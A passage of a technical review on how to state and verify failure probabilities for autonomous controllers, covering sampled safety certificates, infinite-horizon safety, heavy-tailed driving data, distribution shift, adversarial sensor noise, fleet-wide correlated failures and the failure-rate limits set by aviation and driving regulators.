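An earlier method ran out of memory at three variables. The new method can also train the controller and the certificate together. Training both for a three-variable model of the XV-15, a NASA tilt-rotor aircraft, took 23 hours. The trained controllers succeeded in every simulated run, though the guarantee was only 95%.

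The paper's sampling method handles problems with ten variables in about a minute and a half. After training, it recalculates only the network's last layer so that the conditions hold at a million sampled states. Without this step, the network violated a condition at one or more samples in every case study.

For the ten-variable system, the resulting bound on the success probability is above 99.99%. The bound is valid only if the conditions hold throughout the region, but they may fail on up to 0.013% of it. That part could include the depot gate. The sampling result limits the size of that part but not how often the machine enters it.

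### Certificates from samples of the disturbance

The conditions on B also involve an average over the disturbances, which engineers can't calculate without knowing the distribution. Wu, Wagner and colleagues assume that engineers know the dynamics but have only independent samples of the disturbance. The "PAC" in their title stands for "probably approximately correct", a common name for guarantees with both an error probability and a confidence level.

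Their first method uses a function h that is positive on some region inside the safe set and at most zero outside the safe set. For every state x in the safe set and every sampled disturbance d, it requires

h(f(x, d)) ≥ 0.99·h(x)

so none of the sampled disturbances can push the vehicle out of the region where h is positive. The simpler sample-size formula of the scenario approach, with δ as the permitted risk and one parameter for each adjustable coefficient of h, shows how many samples are enough. With confidence 1 − β, the vehicle then stays in the region for one step with probability at least 1 − δ from every state in it, and for T steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^T. The engineers fix h before the run and the confidence covers all states together, so they don't have to divide β among the steps, as they do when a safety filter uses the samples afresh at each step.

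The number of samples is still a problem. With two state variables, a polynomial h of degree four has 15 coefficients, and the formula then requires about 1.4 billion samples for the delivery vehicle's per-step share of one in 36 million at 99% confidence. In one of the team's tests, lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the computing time from 10 to 463 seconds, because each sample adds a condition that must hold over the whole safe set.

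In that test, the worst-case method certified 45% of the safe set. The sampled version, with a permitted risk of δ = 0.01 per step, certified 65%, with at least a 95.1% chance of staying safe for five steps. In a model of a jet engine, however, the sampled version certified nothing, even with a permitted risk of 99% per step.

The team's second method, which worked for the engine, replaces the unknown average of B with the sample average plus an allowance τ for sampling error. In general, though, Wu and colleagues can guarantee only one step this way. The confidence applies to each state separately, and the vehicle's state after the first step depends on chance, so the samples may be misleading about that state.

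For systems made up of linear pieces with added noise, the sampling error is the same at every state within a piece, and the full bound B(x_0) + cT applies, but c then includes τ. At τ = 0.01, a value used in the tests, the bound is at least 1 after 100 steps and so guarantees nothing. The delivery vehicle would need τ below 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, which would take more than 10¹⁶ samples because the sample size grows with 1/τ².

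### Risk that never stops

A warehouse robot or a power station has no natural last step. If its risk of failure per step stays above some fixed positive level after every safe history, it is certain to fail eventually. If the delivery vehicle's risk is exactly one in 36 million per step, its chance of avoiding failure is 99.9% over an hour, 37% over 1,000 hours, and about 1 in 22,000 over 10,000 hours.

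Shares that shrink over time can keep the total within the budget. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, the shares

δ_t = 6ε/(π²t²)

add up to ε over an endless run. They shrink far more slowly than shares that halve at each step, but the vehicle still has to meet them. For an error that follows a bell curve and matters in one direction, the first step needs a margin of 3.2 standard deviations. The last step of the first hour needs 7.1, and a step after a year of continuous driving needs 9.3. The margin keeps growing without limit, so any lane of fixed width eventually becomes too narrow.

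The sum is a valid bound only if the real risk at step t falls at least as fast as δ_t, and choosing smaller shares doesn't reduce that risk. For the risk to fall, the noise must fade or the vehicle must move into states where the noise can do less harm.

### When safety forever is possible

*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) gives an exact condition for a broad class of systems. It assumes that the dynamics, including the controller, are continuous and that the safe set is closed and bounded. It also assumes that the disturbances are independent, have the same distribution at every step, and lie in a closed, bounded set D. Each disturbance must have a positive probability of falling within any given distance of any point in D, however small the distance.

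Under these assumptions, some starting state has a positive probability of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set.

One direction holds because a vehicle that starts in a robust invariant set never leaves it. The other is more surprising, because any positive probability of staying safe forever, however small, implies a worst-case guarantee somewhere in the safe set. Let F(x) be the probability of staying safe forever from state x, and suppose it is positive somewhere.

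1. F has a largest value m on the safe set. This follows from the continuity of the dynamics and the fact that the safe set is closed and bounded.
2. Take a state where F equals m. Its value is the average of F over the possible next states, with unsafe states counting as zero. None of these values is above m, so the average can equal m only if the next state also has the value m, with probability 1.
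3. Let R be the set of all states where F equals m. A run that starts in R stays there with probability 1, so it is safe forever, and m must be 1.
4. Suppose some disturbance in D could still take the vehicle out of R. R is closed and the dynamics are continuous, so all sufficiently similar disturbances would do the same. Together they have positive probability, which contradicts step 3. So R is a robust invariant set.

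The best achievable probability of staying safe forever is therefore either 0 or 1. States outside R can have probabilities in between, because a vehicle that starts there may reach R before it fails.

A value of zero may have no practical importance. With the controller that removes a tenth of the offset, gusts of at most w require a lane that extends 10w to each side. If the lane extends only 9.9w, no robust invariant set fits inside it, and the vehicle is certain to leave eventually. But leaving would take dozens of gusts in a row at almost full strength in the same direction. If all gust strengths up to w are equally likely, the chance of such a sequence during an hour is below 10⁻⁴⁰. The theorem distinguishes endless safety from eventual failure, but it gives no estimate of the time to failure.

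### Reaching a permanently safe region

The theorem also suggests a method. Wu and colleagues first compute a robust invariant set R, then use disturbance samples to bound the probability of reaching it safely. Outside R they require a function h, positive only inside the safe set, to grow by a fixed factor at each step for every sampled disturbance. Since h has an upper limit on the safe set, it can't keep growing for more than some number of steps K. By then the vehicle must have entered R, unless one of the steps broke the pattern. Each step follows it with probability at least 1 − δ, so

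P(safe forever) ≥ (1 − δ)^K

with confidence 1 − β. K counts only the steps until the vehicle reaches R, however long the run lasts.

In the team's first example, R covers 10% of the safe set, and no larger robust invariant set exists. With δ = 0.03, the method certified about 87% of the safe set. The guaranteed probability falls with the number of steps needed to reach R, from 97% for one step to 86% for five and 63% for fifteen. From one starting state, the method gave a lower bound of 94% on the probability of staying safe forever, while the team's finite-horizon method gave a bound close to zero beyond 100 steps.

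The table shows how much of the safe set the method certified in three of its nine test systems, averaged over three runs.

| System | Robust invariant set | Safe forever with probability at least 80% | Safe forever with probability at least 50% | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example, two variables | 10% | 43% | 74% | 247 s |
| Predator and prey populations, two variables | 67% | 89% | 92% | 621 s |
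| Largest system, six variables | 7% | 19% | 73% | 519 s |

For the delivery vehicle, this approach could greatly reduce the data needed. If the vehicle always reached R within 50 steps, the risk allowed per step could rise from 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁵. With 15 coefficients and 99% confidence, about two million samples would then be enough if they were independent, which is 54 hours of recording at ten a second. The computation might still be too slow, since the tests with δ = 0.03 used at most a few thousand samples for polynomials of low degree.

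The samples also can't establish the set D. The method needs the exact limits of the disturbances, though not their distribution, because the vehicle depends on R for the rest of the run and a gust outside D could push it out of R.

### Unbounded noise that fades

*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* shows that safety over an endless run is sometimes possible even with unbounded noise. The probability of ever failing is the sum of the probabilities of first failing at each step, so it can stay within ε if those probabilities decrease fast enough.

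The paper's main example is a system whose expected squared distance from the origin shrinks at a constant rate:

average of |x_t|² ≤ M·ρ^t·|x_0|², with ρ < 1

If every unsafe state has a squared distance of at least a, Markov's inequality limits the probability of being unsafe at step t to M·ρ^t·|x_0|²/a. Adding these limits over all steps gives

P(ever failing) ≤ M·|x_0|² / (a·(1 − ρ))

The vehicle with noisy steering is such a system, with M = 1 and ρ = 0.9. If it starts three centimetres off its line, the bound is 0.9%, ten times the 0.09% from Ville's inequality. The sum is larger because it counts every unsafe step, as the union bound does.

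This is consistent with the theorem of Wu and colleagues, even though they assume bounded disturbances, because the four steps of their argument never use the bound on D. The steps rely on continuous dynamics, a closed and bounded safe set, and disturbances with the same distribution at every step. The vehicle with noisy steering satisfies all of these conditions and has a robust invariant set, which consists of a single point. At zero offset, the noise is multiplied by zero, so the vehicle stays exactly on its line whatever d_t is.

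The paper's other case is noise added to the state, with variance that shrinks over time. The theorem assumes a constant distribution, so it doesn't apply directly. It does apply if the current size of the noise becomes part of the state and shrinks by a fixed factor at each step. The robust invariant set is then the point where both the offset and the noise are zero. The vehicle never reaches this point, but its risk falls as it gets closer.

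A steady crosswind has no such point, because it pushes just as hard on a vehicle in the middle of its lane. If the gusts follow a bell curve, the operator must either accept a guarantee that covers only a finite time or assume a limit on how strong the gusts can be.

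## Why a stated failure probability can be wrong

Every value of ε so far depends on an assumption about the disturbances or on samples of them. If the assumption is wrong, or the samples come from conditions unlike those in service, the delivery vehicle can fail far more often than once in 1,000 missions even if the calculation is correct.

### Tails that nobody has measured

Few data sets contain events as rare as one in 36 million, so engineers usually fit a curve to common events and extend it to rare ones. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) tested this practice on human driving in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*. A self-driving car must predict where nearby cars will go, and many planners turn each prediction into a region that should contain the other car with a stated probability.

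In one paper's review of planners, every planner used a failure probability of 0.001 or higher. At 0.001 per ten seconds, the paper notes, a car would have a safety violation about every three hours. It estimates that human drivers have a failure probability below 10⁻⁷ and argues that automated drivers need 10⁻⁸. The delivery vehicle's budget works out to 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ per ten seconds.

The data came from highD, a collection of vehicle paths that drones recorded above German motorways. Cheng and colleagues made the task as easy as they could. Every test drive had close matches in the training data, and the models were given the lane the driver would end up in. They counted a miss only if the car left its predicted region within two seconds, because a real planner would soon predict again.

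| Model of the other drivers | Result |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | Reasonable down to about 1%, and often wrong by orders of magnitude below that |
| Mixture of two to four bell curves | No better at low probabilities |
| Quantile regression, which fits a region around the stated share of recorded drives | Good above 10%, then rapidly worse |
| Scenario optimisation | About 10⁻⁴ with 40,000 drives in similar situations |

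The figure of 10⁻⁴ is a best case. On highD itself, where few drives resemble any one situation, scenario optimisation could only guarantee failure probabilities between 0.02 and 0.41. Those guarantees were conservative, though, as about 5% of new drives left regions that were guaranteed to lose no more than 14%.

For quantile regression, the smallest probability that the model could predict accurately was inversely proportional to the amount of data. If that trend held, accurately predicting a probability of 10⁻⁸ would take trillions of kilometres of driving data. For comparison, all the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. The delivery vehicle's 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ would take about 1/280 as much data, which is still billions of kilometres.

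Cheng and colleagues argue that no other method can scale better, citing a theorem that reaching an error rate δ takes at least on the order of V/δ examples, where V measures how flexible the model is. But the theorem concerns methods that must work for every possible distribution, so a correct assumption about the shape of the tail would reduce the data needed.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, propose such a shape. They trained neural networks to predict a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, along with the standard deviation of the error. Their data included highD and recordings of automated cars from Waymo and Argoverse 2. Errors beyond five standard deviations were on average about 71,000 times as common as a bell curve implies, which supports Cheng and colleagues' main finding. A curve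 with two fitted numbers, a and k, did far better:

P(error larger than s standard deviations) = (1 + s/a)^{−1/k}

Beyond five standard deviations, the observed frequency averaged 0.88 times the one this curve predicts.

Part of the factor of 71,000 may arise because the network's standard deviation was too small, which engineers could correct without a new curve. This probably happened for sideways movement at one American intersection, where the fitted curve puts 16% of values five or more of the network's standard deviations from the mean. With the correct standard deviation, that share could not exceed 4% for any distribution.

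The shape of the tail matters greatly when each share of the failure probability is small. With typical fitted values of a = 5 and k = 0.21, a risk of one in 36 million corresponds to about 190 standard deviations, compared with 5.6 for a bell curve. Chen and colleagues studied accelerations, so the delivery vehicle's position errors may have a thinner tail, but its engineers would have to show that they do.

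The new curve also produced more realistic crash rates in simulation. Human traffic with bell-curve errors had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, while real traffic would have about 70 over that distance. With the new curve, the rate was 3.1 crashes per million miles, compared with about 2 in reality. But the reported test statistic implies that this run had only about four crashes, so the agreement is weak evidence for the exact shape of the tail.

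#### Simulating rare events

Even when the distribution of disturbances is known, most runs of a random simulation contain only uneventful driving. Importance sampling draws dangerous disturbances more often than they would occur and corrects for this by weighting each run by p/q, where p is the disturbance's real probability and q is the probability of drawing it. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds a confidence level for a finite number of runs.

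*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains that subset simulation splits a rare event into a chain of more likely ones. Suppose one run in ten comes within five metres of another car, one in ten of those comes within four metres, and so on. After six such stages, the probability is one in a million, and each stage needs perhaps a few thousand runs. Practitioners who took part in *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of industrial testing, already use such techniques but find them hard to apply when a scenario has many variables.

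Both methods need fewer simulated runs, but neither supplies p. If engineers take p from a bell curve that understates how often large errors occur, the estimated failure probability will be precise but far too low.

### Conditions that change after calibration

Suppose the delivery vehicle fails on 0.05% of dry missions and 1% of wet ones. If 5% of the test missions were wet, the average failure rate is 0.0975%, just within the budget. In a month when 30% of missions are wet, the rate rises to 0.335%, although the vehicle is the same.

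A common way to detect unfamiliar conditions is to train several networks for the same task and check whether they disagree. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) show that this method can fail. They trained networks to predict the movement of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks all made the same mistake, so their disagreement stayed low throughout the zone, and a safety filter that relied on it let the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with the next observation and becomes more cautious when the two differ. In their example, it steered the car away in time.

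#### When the controller changes other people's behaviour

Installing a new controller can also make the data used to calibrate it out of date. Suppose engineers record pedestrians around a vehicle that drives assertively, use the recordings to calculate a wider safety margin, and install it. Pedestrians may then start stepping out in front of the vehicle because it now always gives way, and the recordings don't include this behavior.

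Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, measured this effect with simulated vehicles that react to one another. They calibrated prediction regions on data from controllers without margins, then gave the controllers margins based on those regions. With three vehicles, the regions missed the true position 40.4% of the time instead of the intended 10%. With two vehicles, they missed it 0.3% of the time instead of the intended 15%, and the needlessly wide margins sometimes led to deadlock.

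Collisions were much rarer than misses, at 2.3% of the three-vehicle runs, because a vehicle can be outside its predicted region without being in anyone's way. The same applies to Cheng and colleagues' results, so a planner may be able to meet its target collision rate even if its prediction regions miss more often than that.

To correct this, Binny and Dixit repeatedly install the new margins, record how everyone behaves, and recalibrate. Four rounds brought the three-vehicle miss rate to 11.0%, or to 7.1% when they also retrained the predictor. The margins are guaranteed to converge if each change in them causes a smaller change in the next round. Without retraining, the margins began to change again after further rounds.

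Engineers can also limit how much the controller changes. If no run is more than twice as likely under the new controller as under the old one, the failure probability can at most double. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) makes the limit on this ratio an adjustable setting and starts from a controller that is known to be safe. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) instead widens the safety margin by an amount that depends on how much the new controller differs from the old one.

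### Margins that adapt

Adaptive conformal inference drops the assumption that the future resembles the calibration data. In this method, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), the margin widens after each miss and narrows slightly after each success. Let δ be the target miss rate and a_t the rate that the method uses to set the margin at step t. After each step,

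a_{t+1} = a_t + η·(δ − miss_t)

where miss_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and η sets the speed of adaptation. If a_t falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite. A miss is then impossible, so a_t can never fall below −η. Adding up all the updates gives

number of misses in T steps ≤ δT + a_1/η + 1

This holds for any sequence of events. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of share-price volatility. During the 2008 financial crisis, fixed margins failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while adaptive margins stayed close to their target.

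This guarantee is weak for the delivery vehicle, however. With δ = a_1 = 0.001 and η = 0.005 (the value Gibbs and Candès used), the formula allows 37 misses an hour, and any of them could be a crash. The first miss would also make the margin infinite for about 800 steps, or 80 seconds, and no moving vehicle can keep an infinite margin. If δ were one in 36 million, a single miss would make the margin infinite for about 1,000 hours.

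Cao and Bansal avoid infinite margins by setting an upper limit calculated from separate calibration runs. Their theorem then limits the share of steps with a large prediction error, but it assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs. The theorem therefore covers the slippery zone only if those runs included similar zones, and it doesn't limit the number of collisions.

Controlling the average too closely also makes the risk at individual steps fluctuate. Even if every step has a miss rate of exactly 0.001, the number of misses in an hour varies by chance, typically by about six either side of 36. A method that holds the count closer to 36 than this has to keep changing the margins even though the risk is constant. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that a method can hold the long-run average to within about 1/√T of the target while keeping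 the risk at individual steps as accurate as ordinary conformal prediction does, up to a constant factor. Tighter control, such as that of the method above with its constant η, makes that risk fluctuate more.

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) also gives bounds over short periods, but converting them into miss rates requires assumptions about how smoothly the errors behave. The method in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) is meant to act before the first miss. It forecasts features such as traffic density and tightens the safety constraints in advance. This greatly reduced collisions in simulated driving, but the guarantee depends on the forecasts being well calibrated.

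### Margins for a range of distributions

Distributionally robust methods keep a probability for the whole run by assuming a limit on the change. Engineers choose a distance r between distributions and calculate a margin that works for every distribution within r of the calibration data. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, apply this to a car that meets two others in a narrow corridor. The margin is

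C + Δ(r)

where C is the ordinary conformal margin and Δ(r) is the allowance for change.

The choice of distance between distributions determines which changes the guarantee covers. One option is the share of runs that may differ in any way. If that share reaches the failure budget, here one run in 1,000, the errors in all the changed runs could be arbitrarily large, so no finite margin is enough. Rahaman and colleagues' experiments instead use the furthest that any error has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and the margin grows by that distance, r. This suits cases where predictions get worse across the board, such as every prediction being 20 centimetres less accurate, but one rare and completely new manoeuvre makes r very large.

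To keep r small, Rahaman and colleagues trained a generative model to produce synthetic prediction errors for current conditions. They measured those conditions by how fast the other cars moved sideways. They tested the method in ten environments, each less like the original than the last, with a target of 90%. Margins from the original data often led to collisions when the car followed a single plan to the end. The robust margins kept the car almost perfectly safe in all ten environments.

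Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know r without some data from the new conditions. They estimate it from test runs in the same or similar environments, so an unprecedented change could exceed the estimate. They also leave for future work any changes that the car itself causes. With 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples, planning took up to half a second per step, five times the delivery vehicle's time limit.

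### Averages that hide a bad case

An average failure rate can hide a dangerous starting point, as it did with the wet ramp earlier, and testing may not reveal it. Suppose one mission in 20,000 starts from a loading bay where low sun blinds the camera, 95% of those missions fail, and no other missions fail. The average failure rate is about 0.005%, a twentieth of the budget. The vehicle has an 80% chance of completing the 4,603 test missions without a failure, most likely because none of them starts at that bay. If a customer then begins to use the bay every morning, the vehicle will fail there on about 19 days out of 20.

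Statisticians call a guarantee marginal if it holds on average over inputs and conditional if it holds at every individual input. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025), for example, gives a marginal guarantee because it certifies a controller over randomly drawn starting states.

Conformal prediction cannot simply be extended to give a conditional guarantee, meaning one that holds at every fixed input. According to *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), any method that does this without assumptions about the distribution must produce intervals of infinite average length when inputs vary continuously. An exact starting position almost never occurs twice, so the data cannot rule out that one particular position always leads to failure. The theorem in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown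 Environments* (2026) nevertheless assumes that the guarantee holds at every fixed starting state, which conformal prediction alone doesn't justify.

Engineers can partly solve this problem by testing groups of starting states separately. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) studies other targets between the two extremes. If the operator divides the delivery vehicle's missions into 20 groups and wants 99% confidence across all of them together, each group needs about 7,600 clean missions, or 152,000 in total. The loading bay would still go unnoticed inside a larger group.

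An optimising planner makes the problem worse because it doesn't choose plans at random. Suppose a safety check wrongly approves one plan in 1,000, independently, and these plans score well because they cut through an obstacle that the model missed. A planner that compares 1,000 plans has a 63% chance of finding at least one of them, and will tend to pick it. *JEPA-Shield* (2026), which checks a robot's plans in this way, states that its guarantee doesn't cover all the candidates together. Applying the guarantee to the chosen plan also requires assuming that the plan resembles the calibration runs.

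### Attackers

An attacker who can choose the disturbance will choose one that causes a failure, however rarely it would occur naturally. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) show how much difference this can make in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. They tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulator, where another vehicle cut in front of the truck while noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

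The truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs with random noise, so the failure probability under such noise is at most 0.23%, with 99% confidence. Warner and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train an adversary that picked the noise at each step. The adversary caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. When they moved the cut-in point five metres closer or further away, the same adversary caused a collision in all 200 runs.

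The 94.6% figure measures how often the adversary succeeded, not how often the truck would crash in traffic. The training rewarded likely noise, but the resulting sequences were still far less probable than those from a second method, which searched for more natural failures and found collisions in 3.1% of runs. The noise came from an assumed bell curve, not from measurements of the truck's sensors. However improbable these sequences are, someone who can tamper with the position readings could still produce them deliberately.

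A guarantee against attackers must therefore treat everything they control as a disturbance in the set D and cover its worst value. It can still treat gusts and ordinary sensor noise as random. If nothing corrects the drift, the margin for the attack is the worst-case Tw, which is much larger than the √T margin for random disturbances.

### One defect in every vehicle

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 delivery vehicles with the same software, and each has a 0.1% chance of failing on today's mission. The expected number of failures is one, even if the failures aren't independent, because expected values always add. The spread around one depends on which causes of failure the vehicles share. In the middle row below, a software update has a 0.05% chance of making every vehicle fail, and each vehicle also has a 0.05% risk of failing on its own.

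| Cause of failure | Expected failures | Standard deviation | Chance of no failures | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent events | 1 | 1 | 37% | 1 in 9 million |
| Half shared, half independent | 1 | 22 | 61% | 1 in 2,000 |
| One shared defect | 1 | 32 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |

In general, for n vehicles that each fail with probability p,

variance of the number of failures = n·p·(1 − p)·(1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

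where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two vehicles. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 1 to 3.3 in a fleet of 1,000, and its effect grows with the fleet.

Shared causes also make a good record less informative. In five days, the fleet completes 5,000 missions, more than the 4,603 that the no-failure test requires. But if the main danger is a kind of weather that affects every vehicle at once, the operator has only five independent observations, not 5,000. After five days without a failure, the operator can conclude with 99% confidence only that fewer than 60% of days are dangerous. Releasing an update to ten vehicles first limits the damage from a defect that appears immediately, but not from one that appears only when it first snows.

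Redundancy inside each vehicle has the same weakness. If two independent systems each fail once in 10,000 missions, they fail together once in 100 million. But if 1% of each system's failures have a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in a million missions, 100 times as often. Cheng and colleagues consider independence a fair assumption for sensor errors but not for predictions of human behaviour. When a driver swerves without warning, every predictor in the car is likely to be wrong at the same time.

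## Failure rates that regulators accept, and whether they can be shown

The authorities that approve aircraft and driverless cars are far less tolerant of failure than an operator who accepts one failed mission in 1,000. Their figures range from about one death in ten million hours of driving to one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Several of these figures are not binding, and no practical test could confirm the smallest ones.

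### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

US airworthiness rules require a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable", and no single failure may cause one. Catastrophic means that at least two people would die, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The rules give no number for "extremely improbable". The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), voluntary guidance in which the Federal Aviation Administration describes one acceptable way to comply. Because the guidance gives the limit as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, a calculated 3 × 10⁻⁹ can pass. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for failures that could kill or seriously injure a few people, and 10⁻⁵ for those that might cause distress and some injuries.

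Each figure is an average, the predicted number of failures over the life of all aircraft of one type divided by their total flight hours. The FAA limits how far this averaging can hide a dangerous phase of flight. If a system matters only during landing and flights average ten hours, spreading the risk over the whole flight would allow a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ per landing, but the guidance allows only 10⁻⁹. Designers also usually have to assume that the conditions an aircraft is built for, such as landing in very poor visibility, will occur. A similar rule for the delivery vehicle would require missions from the wet ramp to meet the limit on their own.

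The ban on catastrophic single failures resembles a worst-case guarantee, because designers must assume that any one part will fail, however unlikely that is, and show that the result is not catastrophic. If they cannot show that several failures are independent, those failures count as a single failure.

These failure rates apply only to hazards that engineers can treat statistically, such as parts that wear out or break. Under the FAA's definitions, a mistake in the design or the code is an error, not a failure. Complex software often can't be tested exhaustively, so the guidance relies on "development assurance", which is planned work to find and correct errors. This work is more rigorous where the consequences of an error are worse. A neural network that steers badly in unusual light is still working as built, so the bad steering is closer to a design error than to a broken part, and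 the usual calculation of 10⁻⁹ from component failure rates doesn't cover it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency extended development assurance to neural networks in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Its "learning assurance" covers the training data, training process and tests. As part of it, the agency asks developers for quantified bounds on how a model will perform on new data. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from models that keep learning in service. An assessment made before release can remain valid for a fixed model, but may become invalid if the model keeps learning.

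### The bands of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, used in chemical plants and factories, among other places. It has four safety integrity levels. For a safety function in continuous use, the 2010 edition sets these bands for the average rate of dangerous failures:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
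| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers choose a level based on how much the function must reduce the risk. As in aviation, they calculate the rate from random hardware failures and address software faults through development methods that are stricter at higher levels. The standard isn't law by itself, but laws and contracts may refer to it.

### Automated driving

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires fully automated vehicles to be free of "unreasonable" risk, meaning that they must be no more dangerous overall than manually driven vehicles in a similar service. Manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria. A footnote offers 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an "indicative" criterion, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars.

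In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, voluntary guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) stress that the footnote is only an example and that a manufacturer could instead count deaths per kilometre, injuries or collisions. The figure also reflects average accident data, whereas under the regulation, manufacturers should consider how well careful and competent drivers perform, where such data exist.

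*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules but left the requirement and its footnote unchanged. It added tests for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h, so that the EU can approve such vehicles in unlimited numbers. The previous limit was 1,500 registrations a year for each type. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests.

Alongside the comparison with human drivers, the EU rules contain requirements that resemble worst-case guarantees. At up to 60 km/h, a vehicle must avoid any unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h. If another road user cuts in, the vehicle must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is at least

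v/(2b) + 0.25 seconds

Here v is the difference in speed and b is a braking rate of 6 metres per second squared. At a difference of 30 km/h, this is 0.94 seconds. The duty applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in. Valet-parking systems must avoid all collisions with anyone who cuts in, crosses or is already in the vehicle's path. Ciuffo and colleagues separately treat the risk from unusual situations outside these requirements, and the manufacturer's acceptance criteria apply to that risk.

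The United Nations adopted its first global rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Manufacturers must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft rules set no single numerical standard. The evidence must include simulation, track tests and road tests, and monitoring continues after release, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

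*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EU regulation, like an earlier UN one, defines unreasonable risk but not risk itself. Both regulations clearly accept that some risk remains. Nolte and colleagues consider this realistic, because a vehicle cautious enough to remove all risk would provide little mobility.

### Dividing a rate among components

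Aviation's 10⁻⁹ is itself a share of a larger budget. According to the FAA, British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems. This left 10⁻⁷ for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

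10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

This applies the union bound to kinds of failure instead of time steps, so the list of failures has to be complete. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, could have a total rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷. The FAA defends the figure by saying that aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service and that the values are not accident-rate goals.

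The delivery vehicle's engineers could divide their failure budget by component and by time step. They might allow a failure probability of 0.0002 for the brakes, 0.0003 for the sensors and 0.0005 for the steering network. Dividing the network's share equally over 36,000 steps gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ per step.

Components can also back one another up, whereas an extra time step can never reduce the risk, because one unsafe step is enough to fail a mission. If a catastrophe requires two independent parts to fail together, their failure probabilities multiply. The FAA's guidance applies this to backups that might be broken without anyone noticing. It limits the chance that the backup is already broken to one in 1,000, which engineers can achieve by checking it more often. The main system is then allowed to fail about once in a million hours, and the combined failure rate is again 10⁻⁹ per hour.

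### The figures converted to time steps

The table divides each hourly limit equally among the decisions of a controller that makes ten per second. The last column applies the no-failure test from earlier.

| Limit | Status | Per hour | Per step | Failure-free hours for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicle leaves the safe set | Operator's choice | 10⁻³ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 4,603 |
| Deaths, EU footnote | Indicative | 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹² | 46 million |
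| Dangerous failures, IEC 61508 level 4, upper end | Voluntary standard | 10⁻⁸ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ | 460 million |
| Each catastrophic failure condition, FAA | Voluntary guidance, average | 10⁻⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 4.6 billion |

These rates measure different events. The delivery vehicle can leave its safe set without hurting anyone, so its budget of 10⁻³ would be compatible with the EU's 10⁻⁷ if it caused at most one death for every 10,000 such failures.

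The assumed shape of the error distribution matters even more at the aviation limit than for the delivery vehicle. If errors follow a bell curve and only errors in one direction matter, the required margin grows from 5.4 standard deviations for the vehicle's current share to 7.5 for the aviation share of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. With the heavier-tailed curve that Chen and colleagues fitted to driving data, it grows from about 190 to about 3,500.

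### Why testing alone falls short

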